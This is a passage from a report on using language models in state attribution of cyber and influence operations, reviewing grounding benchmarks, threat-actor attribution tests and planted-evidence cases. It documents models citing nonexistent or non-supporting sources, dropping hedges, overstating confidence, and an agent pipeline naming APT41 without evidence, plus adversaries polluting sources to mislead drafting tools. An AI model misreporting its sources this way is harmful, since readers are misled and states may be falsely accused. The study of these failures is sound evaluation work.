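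## Tests of whether AI summaries stay true to their sources

Controlled tests are a better guide than known cases to how often language models misreport their sources, because false accusations based on AI drafts could easily stay hidden. The tester gives a model documents, or lets it search for them, and then compares its text with the documents. A text is source-grounded if the documents support every claim in it. The tests described here use business documents, news and scientific papers, not intelligence reports, but they measure several of the faults that could undermine an attribution.

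### How a model writes from documents

An analyst often has more material than a model can handle well at once, so the drafting tool first splits the documents into passages and picks out those that best match the analyst's request, a step called retrieval. The tool then places these passages in the model's context, which is all the text the model works from when it writes. The context also contains the request and usually an instruction to use only the supplied material. The model generates the draft one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it calculates how probable every possible next word is, based on the context and on patterns from its training.

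An instruction to stick to the source passages is just more text in the model's context. It makes words that the passages support more probable but doesn't block others, so the model may still call a fake think tank Russian when nothing in the file identifies its owner.

A draft can also go wrong because the search that supplies the model's sources misses a relevant passage. Suppose a security company's report links some accounts to a contractor on page 3, and explains on page 9 that the only link is one shared server. A search for who ran the accounts might return page 3 but not page 9. The model could then follow its instruction and write only sentences that match the passages it received, but the draft would still omit the caveat. A test that gives the model the whole document cannot measure this fault.

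### Answering from a supplied document

Google DeepMind (2024) launched one of the main tests, FACTS Grounding, with 1,719 examples. Each example has a document of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 English words), a question or other request, and an instruction such as "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context". The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law.

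In the current version, two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, grade the answers. An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. It also fails if it is too vague to be useful, because otherwise a model could score well by saying almost nothing.

In December 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed on 74.2% of the examples, according to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 36.2%. Newer models were not always better. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on this test, even though it led the overall ranking for factual accuracy. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the scores don't describe current tools, but they show that a plain instruction to stick to the document did not ensure that models complied.

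A score of 74% does not mean that a quarter of the claims were unsupported. If an answer contains 20 claims and each independently has a 1.5% chance of being unsupported, the chance that the whole answer passes is:

> (1 − 0.015)^20 ≈ 0.74, or 74%

A model could therefore get 98.5% of its claims from the document and still fail on one answer in four. The strict rule suits attribution, though, because the only unsupported sentence in a long report can be the one that accuses a state.

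The judges are unreliable. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 answers, and the published percentages imply that the raters found 68 ungrounded. As judges, GPT-5 passed 22 of those 68 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35. Of the 252 answers that the raters accepted, GPT-5 failed 69 and Gemini failed 42. If the judges made mistakes at the same rates on the leaderboard, human raters would have accepted about 90% of the answers from a model that scored 74%. This correction is rough, because a judge may be more lenient towards some models than others, but it suggests that the best models were more faithful than their scores indicate.

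*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports a higher top score on the first version of the test, 83.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. That version's judges were far more lenient, so the drop from 83.6% to 74.2% is not evidence that models became less faithful. One of those judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, passed 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers in the later comparison.

### Summarising without adding anything

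Summarising is a narrower task because the model has no question to answer and only has to avoid adding to the text. Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, has ranked models on this task since 2023. It has each model summarise a private set of articles, then uses its own software to detect summaries with unsupported content.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper on Vectara's work, reports that both specialised detectors and general-purpose judge models still struggle to spot claims that the source does not support. It introduces FaithJudge, a judge model that receives examples of errors marked by people. The resulting ranking covers summaries, answers to questions and text written from data. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists error rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, an open model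 from the Chinese company Alibaba. The rate was 15.85% for GPT-4o and 11.94% for its successor, GPT-4.1.

Even the lowest of these rates would matter in an office that handles many reports. If analysts used a model with a 6.26% error rate to summarize 50 threat reports a week, about three summaries a week would contain something the original did not support. Vectara has since introduced a harder test with more complex business documents, designed to challenge GPT-5 and models of its generation.

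### The broadcasters' study of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, used journalists instead of software as judges. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, editorial slant and context.

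They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, which raised the average considerably. The combined rate for the other three assistants was about 34%. The assistants have changed since, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited these figures in July 2026.

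Some of the individual mistakes would be serious in an attribution. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's website about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A model making the same mistake could report that a security company had cleared a contractor when the company had said nothing about the contractor. Copilot took a Czech politician's praise of NATO from an interview and presented it as fact. A model could turn a minister's accusation into an established finding in the same way. ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky, although the article it cited named the right speaker.

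The assistants also refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), compared with 3% in an earlier BBC study. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini had offered an explanation where a good reporter would have admitted that nobody knew. In attribution, the correct answer is often that nobody knows who ran the operation, so a tool that almost always gives an answer is a poor fit unless its designers have trained or instructed it to decline.

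### Three kinds of citation error

Some AI tools search the web and write long reports with dozens of links. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du et al., 2025) tested several of them on 100 research tasks written by specialists. For each cited claim, software opened the linked page, and an AI model judged whether the page supported the claim. About 90% of Perplexity's citations passed, compared with roughly 75–80% for the tools from Google and OpenAI. However, Google's tool produced several times as many supported citations per report as Perplexity's.

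A failed citation can mean three quite different things:

- **An invented source.** ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all gave the broadcasters realistic links to pages that did not exist.
- **A real source that does not support the claim.** Perplexity wrote that the German news programme *Tagesschau* had called Viktor Orbán's rule authoritarian and illiberal, but the cited page did not contain this.
- **A true claim with the wrong citation.** The fact is correct and another document supports it, but the link leads elsewhere, as may have happened with some of the faulty ENISA footnotes.

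The BBC/EBU companion toolkit also separates invented links from misleading claims about sources, but the headline results do not show how common each error was. In those results, 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems and 20% had significant accuracy problems, so at least 11% had the first without the second. Not all of these were true claims with wrong citations, because some gave no source at all.

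When attributing an operation to a state, the most dangerous of the three errors is probably citing a real source that does not support the claim. A wrong citation for a true claim wastes a reviewer's time, but the attribution is still correct. An invented source is easier to expose, because anyone with access who looks for it will find nothing. A real threat report can be found, and it may even discuss the accused state and the accounts in question, so only a close reader will notice that the company called the link tentative.

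The evidence for that danger is indirect, because the tests count errors but do not measure the harm those errors cause. If a report mainly cites classified or proprietary records that its reviewers cannot open, an invented source becomes as hard to detect as an inaccurate summary of a real one, and it could matter more because there is no evidence behind it.

### How qualifications get lost

Summaries have to leave things out, and words such as "possibly" are tempting to cut because the sentence still reads well without them. The following edits show how a cautious finding can become an accusation.

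| Edit | Result | What the reader no longer learns |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accounts possibly linked to a Russian contractor, according to one vendor | – |
| Cut the source | Accounts possibly linked to a Russian contractor | Only one company makes the claim |
| Cut "possibly" | Accounts linked to a Russian contractor | The company was unsure |
| Replace "linked to" with "run by" | Accounts run by a Russian contractor | The link might be only a shared server or a former customer |
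| Shorten to a label | A Russian operation | The suspect is a private firm, which may have had any client |

A human editor could defend almost any of these changes as tightening the prose, but a model can make them all at once, leaving no intermediate version for anyone to question.

Some invented numbers show how far the meaning moves. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the link is real. If it is, there is a 60% chance that the contractor ran the accounts and did not merely rent someone a server. If the contractor did run them, there is a 50% chance that its client was the Russian state. The probability of a state operation is then:

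> 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12%

A reader who takes "a Russian operation" to mean one run by the Russian state would accept as fact a claim that counts as "very unlikely" under ICD 203.

A grounding test would catch only some of these changes. A strict judge should fail the summary that says "a Russian operation", because the vendor did not claim that. But the summary that drops "according to one vendor" might well pass, since every remaining word comes from the source. Small substitutions are also hard to catch. In the broadcasters' study, ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", whereas the Spanish source suggested he lacked "preparation". The broadcaster considered the difference important, but a quick comparison of the two texts could easily miss it.

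Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts and looked for conclusions broader than the originals. For example, a model might change a finding that a treatment "was effective" in the patients studied to a claim that it "is effective". Most of the models overgeneralised. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases, even with a prompt that asked for accuracy.

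Asking for accuracy roughly doubled the chance of an overgeneralised conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary. It isn't clear why. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones, although the newest in the study date from early 2025. An agency therefore cannot assume that asking for accuracy or using a more recent model will preserve its caveats, and should test both on its own kind of text.

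The scientific summaries mostly lost limits on whom a finding applied to. A summary of an attribution can also lose the claim's source, its confidence level or the distinction between a company and a government. Both kinds of error broaden a claim without changing its subject, so the summary still looks familiar to someone who knows the original.

### How models handle words of probability

A summary that keeps a word like "likely" can still be unfaithful if the model gives the word a different meaning. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared the probabilities that models and people assign to such words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some words but not on others, and the results changed with Chinese contexts. This is a problem for analysts who use one model on reports in several languages.

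In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Belém and colleagues gave models statements about how certain a speaker was and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. Most of the ten models gave answers similar to people's. But the models' answers depended more than people's on whether the underlying claim was true, which should have been irrelevant because the question was about what the speaker thought.

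This tendency could bias attributions against states that are often suspected. If a company writes that it is "possible" that State A ran some accounts, and the model's training data strongly associate State A with such accounts, the model may interpret the word as a higher probability than the company meant. It might give a lower number for the same wording about an unusual suspect. The study is two years old and did not test attributions, so it is not a reliable guide to the size of this effect in current models. An agency can avoid much of the problem by having the model copy the original term and its official range instead of interpreting the term.

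Copying likelihood terms from the sources works only when the sources share a scale. British and American scales do not match, so a model that merges assessments from both countries has to keep both terms, with their ranges. Otherwise, its summary will contain a judgement that neither government made.

### Falling error rates and comparisons with people

The BBC part of the broadcasters' study offers the clearest evidence of progress. BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of answers from December 2024 and 37% of those from mid-2025. The share of answers that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%, and the number with no direct source fell from 25 to one. Accuracy improved less. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity showed no improvement in accuracy.

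The comparison is imperfect because the BBC changed some questions and definitions between the rounds and had only 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. It also used paid or business versions of three of the four assistants in the first round but free versions in the second, so if paid versions are better, the assistants improved more than the figures show. They have quite likely improved further since then, but the benchmark scores do not show steady progress from one model to the next.

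These error rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often people make the same mistakes. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies of medical articles and found that the cited source did not properly support the claim in 16.9% of cases. About half of these errors were major, and the error rate showed no sign of improving over time. The overall rate is close to the failure rates of the AI research tools, though the studies counted errors differently and the medical articles had usually been through peer review.

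People did better than models in the one direct comparison of summaries here. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in a model's summary as in a person's. At that odds ratio, if 10% of the human summaries had contained such a generalisation, 35% of the models' summaries would have, which is 3.5 times the share. The human authors were summarising science for a specialist readership, so they may have been more careful than a tired analyst with a deadline.

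Neither FACTS Grounding nor the broadcasters' study included answers written by people. We therefore don't know how many of the participating journalists' own articles would pass the five criteria they applied to AI answers, or how often an analyst answering 1,719 requests from long documents would add an unsupported claim. Without those measurements, a score of 74% shows that a model makes mistakes, but not that it is worse than the person it would replace.

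### What these results mean for intelligence reporting

Intelligence agencies should expect the same types of error, because an AI can drop a caveat or misquote a document on any subject. The error rates in these tests are a much weaker guide. FACTS Grounding deliberately avoided requests that needed expert knowledge, logical reasoning or interpretation of an author's intent, all of which an attribution needs. This suggests that intelligence drafts would contain more errors than the tests indicate. However, the broadcasters tested free consumer products that had to find their own sources, whereas an agency can use a better model, choose the documents itself and pay for a tool that links each sentence to a passage. Those differences suggest fewer errors.

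Threat reports also differ from typical business documents, which state most things plainly. A threat report may qualify nearly every important sentence, so its summary has more qualifications to preserve. Intelligence reports contradict one another, and some are wrong or contain state propaganda. A grounding test scores a summary against the supplied document, whether or not that document is correct, so a model that faithfully repeats a false accusation gets full marks.

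The tests also count all errors equally. An unsupported detail about window-cleaning robots, the subject of one FACTS document, fails an answer just as an invented culprit would. A model with a 5% error rate would get the same score whether it made only harmless mistakes about dates or made most of its mistakes in the sentence that names the actor.

A more useful test would start with published threat reports in which specialists had marked every hedge, every source and the degree of state involvement. Models and human analysts would summarise the same reports under the same time limit, and reviewers who did not know who had written each summary would count the qualifications it kept. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 8% in the rate of overstated attributions, the test would need about 1,050 summaries from the models and as many from the analysts.

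## Tests of whether AI names the right actor

A model that summarises threat reports faithfully may still be bad at working out who ran an operation. Researchers have tested attribution separately, mostly with reports on computer intrusions. In the easier tests, the model only has to find the culprit's name in the report. In the harder ones, the testers remove the name and the model has to infer it from the evidence.

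### Finding the culprit in a report

In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 threat reports about 86 hacking groups. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, whereas earlier studies with better results had used single sentences or short paragraphs.

The models had two tasks. In the first, they read a report and extracted the group responsible, the campaign's start date, the software flaws it exploited and the method of attack. In the second, they received a group's name and description and had to supply other facts from memory, such as its country, its goals and whether it was a state actor or a criminal gang.

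The researchers then tried two common ways to improve the results. They added a few solved examples to the prompt, and they fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on solved cases.

| Task | Model | No examples | With examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the group from a report | GPT-4o | 87% | 84% | 68% |
| | Gemini | 89% | 82% | 80% |
| | Mistral | 89% | 82% | 68% |
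| Give a named group's country | GPT-4o | 70% | 56% | 60% |
| | Gemini | 73% | 71% | 68% |
| | Mistral | 78% | 64% | 60% |

The country scores are more worrying for attribution. Even with the group identified, the models failed to give the right country for 22–30% of groups. A model drafting an attribution could therefore copy the group's name correctly from its source and still name the wrong state.

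Examples and fine-tuning lowered every score in the table, although they helped with some other facts, such as a group's goals. The training set had only about 245 reports, so the result does not show that fine-tuning always makes models worse at naming actors.

The study's finding that Gemini and Mistral identified the type of group only 2% of the time is probably misleading. The models had probably misunderstood the categories, which included both "nation-state actor" and "spy" even though the two overlap. Gemini's score rose to 54% once it had seen a few examples.

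To measure consistency, Mezzi and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on the fine-tuned models and the models given examples, with settings that minimised randomness. The ranges for accuracy were at most two percentage points wide for extraction and six for recall from memory. Two points is small beside an error rate of 11% or more, although the researchers treat the inconsistency as a serious weakness. But the ranges do not show how often an analyst who asked twice would get two different actors, because individual answers can change while overall accuracy stays the same.

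### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

Suppose a model names the culprit in 100 cases. It is 90% confident in 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75%. It is 60% confident in the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The error is:

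> 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.75) + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.60) = 0.09

Mezzi and colleagues also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0. A wrong answer at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the total before averaging, while a right answer at the same confidence adds 0.01.

Of the three models, only GPT-4o provided the probabilities needed to measure calibration. Its calibration error was 0.16 for extracting a group's name and 0.19 for giving the group's country. With examples in the prompt, the country figure doubled to 0.38 while accuracy fell from 70% to 56%. If a model were overconfident by 0.38, a culprit it rated at 90% ("very likely" under ICD 203) would have about an even chance of being the right one.

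These probabilities apply only to the model's choice of words, not to the quality of the report. If a report attributes an operation to the wrong group, a model can copy the name with 99% confidence and be perfectly calibrated, because the test counts the copy as correct.

### Do newer models extract names better?

In October 2026, Qian ran three newer models on the same collection of reports for *From Unreliable to Usable*: two cheap models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. The cheap models found at least 95% of the groups they should have, but only 28–34% of the group names they returned were correct. GPT-6.1-Sol did about as well as DeepSeek on a combined measure.

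Qian counted every name a model returned, including groups that the report mentioned only in passing, and compared them with a short list of main culprits. The results therefore do not mean that models have become worse since Mezzi and colleagues' study.

Most of the mistakes were background mentions, which appeared in the report but did not belong to the incident. They made up 65.6% of items in a weighted sample of everything the models extracted, including flaws and techniques as well as groups. Another 19.9% were relevant but missing from the answer key, and only 1.2% had no support in the text. Other language models did most of this sorting, so the shares are approximate, but they suggest that a search for invented names would miss the most common error. For example, if a report notes that a phishing email resembles earlier ones by APT28, a Russian hacking group, a model may list APT28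 as a culprit, and a reviewer who searches the report for the name will find it.

The models' stated confidence averaged more than 80%, but 5% to 32% of their answers were correct, depending on the type of item. The strict answer key explains some of that gap, but Qian found that the models were still overconfident when relevant items outside the key counted as correct.

Agreement among five repeated runs was a better guide overall, but it worked badly for the names that recurred most. When Qian ranked the actor names by how often they recurred, 11 of the top 13 were wrong. If a report repeatedly mentions a group for comparison, the AI will keep naming that group however many times the analyst repeats the question.

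Better results are possible with a strong model and a lot of human work. In *The CTI Echo Chamber*, Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's o3 to extract data from 13,308 threat reports. Two experts checked 100 of them, and the output scored 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both wrong answers and omissions. But the researchers had also reviewed every actor name by hand to merge different spellings and aliases. In the checked reports, o3 sometimes supplied a title that was missing from the file, probably by inferring it from the web address. This is harmless for a title, but inferring a missing actor's name in the same way would fabricate an attribution.

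### Inferring the culprit from evidence

*CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024), an early set of tests for security analysis, includes the harder kind of test, in which a model must name the actor. Its successor, *AthenaBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025), used GPT-5 to rewrite 100 published threat reports as lists of behaviour and replace the group's name with "they". People then checked that no clue such as "the Russian GRU hacking group" remained. The model being tested had to name the group.

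GPT-5 named the right actor in 39% of cases, GPT-4o in 35% and GPT-4 in 31%. With only 100 cases, these differences could easily be due to chance, and GPT-5's true rate could plausibly be from about 30% to 49%. GPT-5 scored much higher, 92%, on the same benchmark's questions about general knowledge of the field.

With web search, GPT-5 reached 63%, but some of that gain may come from finding the original report. One sample item lists three unusual malware names and several web addresses, and searching for them would probably turn up the report that names the group. That would help an analyst with an old case, but not with a new operation, which has no such report.

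Models do much better when they choose from a list of candidates. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 linked activity to the right candidate 89% of the time. The paper also finds that models give too much weight to common features. For example, a model may treat the use of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool that many groups share, as evidence for a particular group. In the odds calculation, such a tool has a likelihood ratio close to 1, but the models treat it as much higher.

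Specialised training seems to help a great deal, though the main evidence comes from an unusual test. In *CYLENS*, Liu, Jang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a large collection of threat reports, then asked them to name the actor behind newly disclosed threats that they had kept out of the training data. GPT-4o got 40.31% right. The smallest specialised model got 79.52% and a medium-sized one 83.74%, though both are far smaller than GPT-4o.

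But their test cases came from notices about software flaws, such as Oracle's and Adobe's security bulletins, and many unrelated attackers can exploit the same flaw. The correct answers also follow particular conventions. In one case the correct "threat actor" was Mirai, a network of hijacked devices, and OpenAI's o1 lost the point for describing an "outside attacker". A model trained on similar material learns what kind of answer is scored as correct.

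The specialised models also learned from cases that were too easy. In one sample exercise, a company's computers contact internet addresses "known to be associated with APT28", and the correct answer is APT28, which teaches a model to repeat an attribution someone else has already made.

GPT-4o took part in all these later tests, and its scores show how much depends on the question.

| Test | GPT-4o's task | Correct |
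|---|---|---|
| Mezzi and colleagues | Extract the group from a report that names it | 87% |
| Meng and colleagues | Link activity to one of several candidates | 87% |
| Mezzi and colleagues | Give the country of a named group | 70% |
| Liu and colleagues | Name the actor behind a new threat | 40% |
| Alam and colleagues (*AthenaBench*) | Infer the group from an anonymised report | 35% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise the same model as 87% or 35% accurate at "threat actor attribution". Only the last two tasks resemble the work of an analyst who does not yet know who is responsible. There seem to be no published scores on such tasks for models released in 2026, so the strongest current models may score considerably higher.

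### When the answer key is itself an attribution

These tests mark an answer as correct if it matches a published attribution. In most cases nobody has independent proof of who was responsible, so the tests measure agreement with the security companies that wrote the reports.

If an answer key contained 100 attributions from the industry's published record and 10 were wrong, a model that had memorised the record would score 100%. It would rank above a model that named the right actor every time, which would score 90%.

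For the Ghostwriter campaign, an answer key based on Germany's statement would have required "Russian military intelligence", while one based on Mandiant's report would have required a link to Belarus. An answer of "unresolved" would have been marked wrong under both.

A simpler problem is that a test that accepts only one name for each group will reject some correct answers, because companies name groups independently. Suarez-Roman and colleagues list 13 other names for APT28. In one of Qian's checks, accepting aliases raised a model's precision on actor names (the share of returned names that are correct) from 0.39 to 0.57 without any change to its answers. But accepting every alias can let wrong answers pass, because companies draw the boundaries between groups differently. For example, Suarez-Roman and colleagues treat Nobelium as another name for APT29, but the French cybersecurity agency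 does not.

Some cases may also contain too little evidence for anyone to solve. In *Kitten or Panda?*, Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2026) examined public databases of hacking groups and found that only 6.4% of the groups had even one technique that no other group used. Adding techniques from the underlying reports raised the share to 14.7%. Real investigators also have malware samples and server records, but when a case describes only techniques, the right answer will often be that several groups fit. AI agents may make this more common. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) describes agents that its researchers set up to operate like five well-known groups.

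A single accuracy score also counts very different mistakes the same way. If the correct answer is APT29, then "APT28", "Lazarus Group" and "I don't know" are all marked wrong, although APT28 is also linked to Russia, Lazarus Group is linked to North Korea, and "I don't know" names no country. The published *AthenaBench* score does not show how many of GPT-5's 61 failures would have blamed the wrong country. That number would be much more useful for estimating the risk of a false accusation.

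### A team of six AI agents

An analyst would rarely ask a model for a culprit and publish the reply. Agencies are more likely to build a system with several stages, and in June 2026 Dimyanoglu (2026), in *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, described one that he had built as a weekend project. It used AI agents to apply structured analytic techniques, which are methods intended to reduce bias by making analysts test alternatives and assumptions. It had six stages:

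1. An interviewer asked the customer what they wanted to know and why, then broke the main question into smaller ones.
2. A collection planner matched these to sources from a trusted list, gave each source a reliability score and avoided relying on any single source.
3. A collector retrieved relevant passages word for word, without interpreting them. To avoid confirmation bias, it did not know the question.
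4. A coordinator chose which analytic techniques to use.
5. A group of analyst agents generated scenarios, tried to refute them, weighed the evidence and checked assumptions. They could ask for more material.
6. A reporter wrote up the result, with a key assessment that a reader could absorb in under 30 seconds.

As designed, this process is more careful than the one many human teams follow. Dimyanoglu tested it with a question about Chinese cyber operations in a move against Taiwan. The finished report named specific targets and APT41, a Chinese hacking group, although the material the system had collected mentioned neither China nor Taiwan.

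The customer's question mentioned China, so the system did not pick the country by itself. But it had collected no evidence for APT41 or the targets, and both presumably came from the model's training data. APT41 is a plausible guess, and a reader who knew the field might well have accepted it. The report looked as though several analysts had tested that guess against alternatives, but they had no relevant evidence to test it with.

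Dimyanoglu notes that he tried only one question with one small model and had no controls. The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not how often, or whether a stronger model would have detected the gap. A useful control would give the system the same irrelevant material with questions about several other countries. If it named a well-known group each time, that would show the names were coming from the question and the model's memory.

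Dimyanoglu's system named an actor even though it had no relevant names to choose from. Qian measured a different failure, in which models given reports full of group names chose the wrong ones but rarely invented any. A simple program could have caught the error in Dimyanoglu's system by checking whether every actor in the report appeared in the collected passages, though it would miss a wrongly named actor that the passages mentioned only as background.

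### The pull towards familiar culprits

There is good reason to suspect that models blame familiar actors too readily, because the public record they learn from is lopsided. Russia was the subject of about half the influence operation reports that Pamment and Smith sampled. Suarez-Roman and colleagues found that 96% of the intrusion reports they studied were in English and 1% in Chinese, and that security companies tend to concentrate on particular regions and industries. Even a very active state will appear less often as a culprit if those companies rarely serve its victims.

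Aliases could add to the imbalance. A model may fail to connect an obscure alias with other information about the same group, and instead give a more famous name that appeared alongside similar evidence.

Models may also have seen the test cases during training, which would hide the problem. Mezzi and colleagues deliberately used groups that the models should already have known. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o scored 48.33% on older threats and 40.31% on new ones. Familiarity with the older threats may explain the gap, or new threats may be harder because less information about them is available.

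Favouring a usual suspect can be reasonable, since past behaviour is legitimate evidence. But an accuracy score doesn't show whether a model weighed that evidence sensibly or blamed the usual suspect by default. Suppose Russia is responsible for 49 of 100 test cases. A model that always answers "Russia" scores 49%, which might look respectable, but it falsely accuses Russia in the other 51 cases. To detect this bias, testers would have to report how often a model blames each country for operations that country did not run.

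Nobody seems to have published that measurement for attributions. The nearest evidence concerns how models treat countries in other tasks:

- Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models judge 4,800 statements and varied what the models were told about who wrote them. According to the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, the models were strongly biased against authors described as Chinese, even when the text was identical.
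- *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) tests whether models prefer one country's account of historical conflicts involving the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union.
- *Do language models favor their home countries?* found that the Chinese model DeepSeek favoured China but also rated some Western leaders highly.

These studies make bias in attribution more plausible but do not establish it, because a model that rates an essay lower when its author is Chinese may still weigh server records fairly. The third study also suggests that the direction of any bias could depend on who built the model. If so, two allied agencies using different models might reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

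A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could write several versions of a file about a fake news site, changing only which country the evidence pointed to. It would be reasonable for the AI's answers to differ somewhat between countries, since the countries' records differ. Files with no evidence about the culprit would be more revealing, because naming any state would be an error.

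### Influence operations remain largely untested

Almost all of these results concern intrusions. There seems to be no published test of how accurately a language model can name the state behind a network of accounts or a set of propaganda articles.

Research on influence operations has concentrated on whether accounts are working together rather than on who is behind them. *TeleTwin* (2026) simulates crisis discussions on Telegram, so researchers know which accounts belong to an operation and can test their detection methods. It reviews earlier methods that look for signs such as groups of pages posting the same links within a short time. *Beyond Content* (2026) looks for the actors in information operations through their behaviour instead of the text they post. A method that detects coordination can classify every account correctly without revealing whether a government, a party or an advertising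 firm is paying for them.

Models would probably be less accurate at naming the state behind an influence operation than the state behind an intrusion. Intrusion reports contain malware names, addresses and other details that may be tied to one group. A file on an influence operation may contain mostly slogans, posting times and political context, which fit many culprits. GPT-5 scored only 60% on Meng and colleagues' test of profiling actors by their language and style, a skill that matters more for attributing propaganda than for attributing intrusions.

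The intrusion tests also omit some of the most important answers, including whether a state ordered an operation, encouraged it or merely benefited from it. A useful test for influence operations would need cases run by domestic parties and commercial firms, such as the influencer campaign that a Romanian party reportedly paid for. It would also need unsolved cases. For example, the users of the "Bogus Bylines" accounts appeared to be in Iran, but their sponsor is unknown, so "the Iranian government" should count as a wrong answer.

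## Planted evidence and polluted sources

No adversary misled the AI agents that blamed APT41 without evidence. But a government, a political group or a hired firm could deliberately push a draft towards the wrong culprit without access to the model. It could leave false clues in the operation itself, publish false reports about who ran it, or flood the web with its own version of a story that few others have covered.

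A false flag, an operation built to look like someone else's work, takes planning. False reports and mass publication take less planning, because the culprit can use them after investigators have found the real evidence.

### Russian followers in Alabama

In October 2017 Roy Moore, the Republican candidate in a special election for the US Senate in Alabama, suddenly gained about 20,000 Twitter followers, most of which looked like Russian bots. His campaign denied buying them and blamed his Democratic opponent, Doug Jones. Moon (2017), in *Roy Moore’s Twitter account sees a Russian invasion*, thought this unlikely, since Jones had been on Twitter for only a few weeks.

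Fourteen months later the *New York Times* obtained an internal report by a group of Democratic technology experts who had worked against Moore. The group wrote that it had "orchestrated an elaborate 'false flag' operation" to plant the idea that a Russian botnet was amplifying Moore's campaign. The project had a budget of $100,000. One participant was Jonathon Morgan, whose company, New Knowledge, also wrote a report on genuine Russian operations for the Senate Intelligence Committee. Jones (2019), by then a senator, sent the *Times* article and others to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) and requested an investigation. There is no evidence that he knew about the project.

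It is still unclear who bought the followers. The group took credit for the scandal but did not say in its report whether it had bought the accounts. Morgan said the ruse did "not ring a bell", and New Knowledge denied using Twitter at all in its Alabama work, according to the FEC's *Factual and Legal Analysis* (2022). But a write-in candidate whom the project's Facebook page supported saw his following jump from about 100 to about 10,000. The commissioners dismissed the case on campaign finance grounds without settling the question. Either the group staged Russian support for Moore, or it claimed credit for something it had not done, as the Russian operators in OpenAI's "false front" case did.

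Followers are poor evidence because people can't control who follows them. In 2017, people argued publicly about whether Jones's campaign was responsible, but overlooked sympathisers acting without his knowledge. A model summarising the coverage at the time would have found thousands of Russian-looking accounts and an unsupported accusation from an interested party, so even a faithful summary could have pointed to Russia.

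### Fake experts who blamed Ukraine

In an affidavit of 4 September 2024, the US Justice Department implicated the Russian firm Social Design Agency in Doppelgänger, a campaign known for cloning news outlets' websites. Soon afterwards, accounts on X began posting videos in which well-known investigators of Russian operations appeared to change their minds. *Stormkiller*, a report by Alethea, a company that tracks online threats, describes a network of 77 accounts that posted the videos and at least 420 automated accounts that reposted them.

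One video, posted on 10 September, carried Microsoft's branding and quoted Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, as calling a related operation a "complex and dangerous project of Ukraine". The automated accounts reposted it at least 76 times in under a minute. Higgins publicly called the video a fake. Eight days later, another video used the name of Check First, an organisation that had helped expose the operations, to claim that Ukrainians had produced over 20,000 fakes since July.

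The operators forged the second opinion, so they did not need to alter any server records. An AI drafting tool that follows ICD 203 and looks for alternative explanations might find this one, apparently from the best-qualified critics of the original theory, and report that experts disagree. Russia would benefit from that statement even if no reader came to believe that Ukraine was responsible. An analyst who checked Higgins's own account, as ICD 206's preference for original sources implies, would have found the denial.

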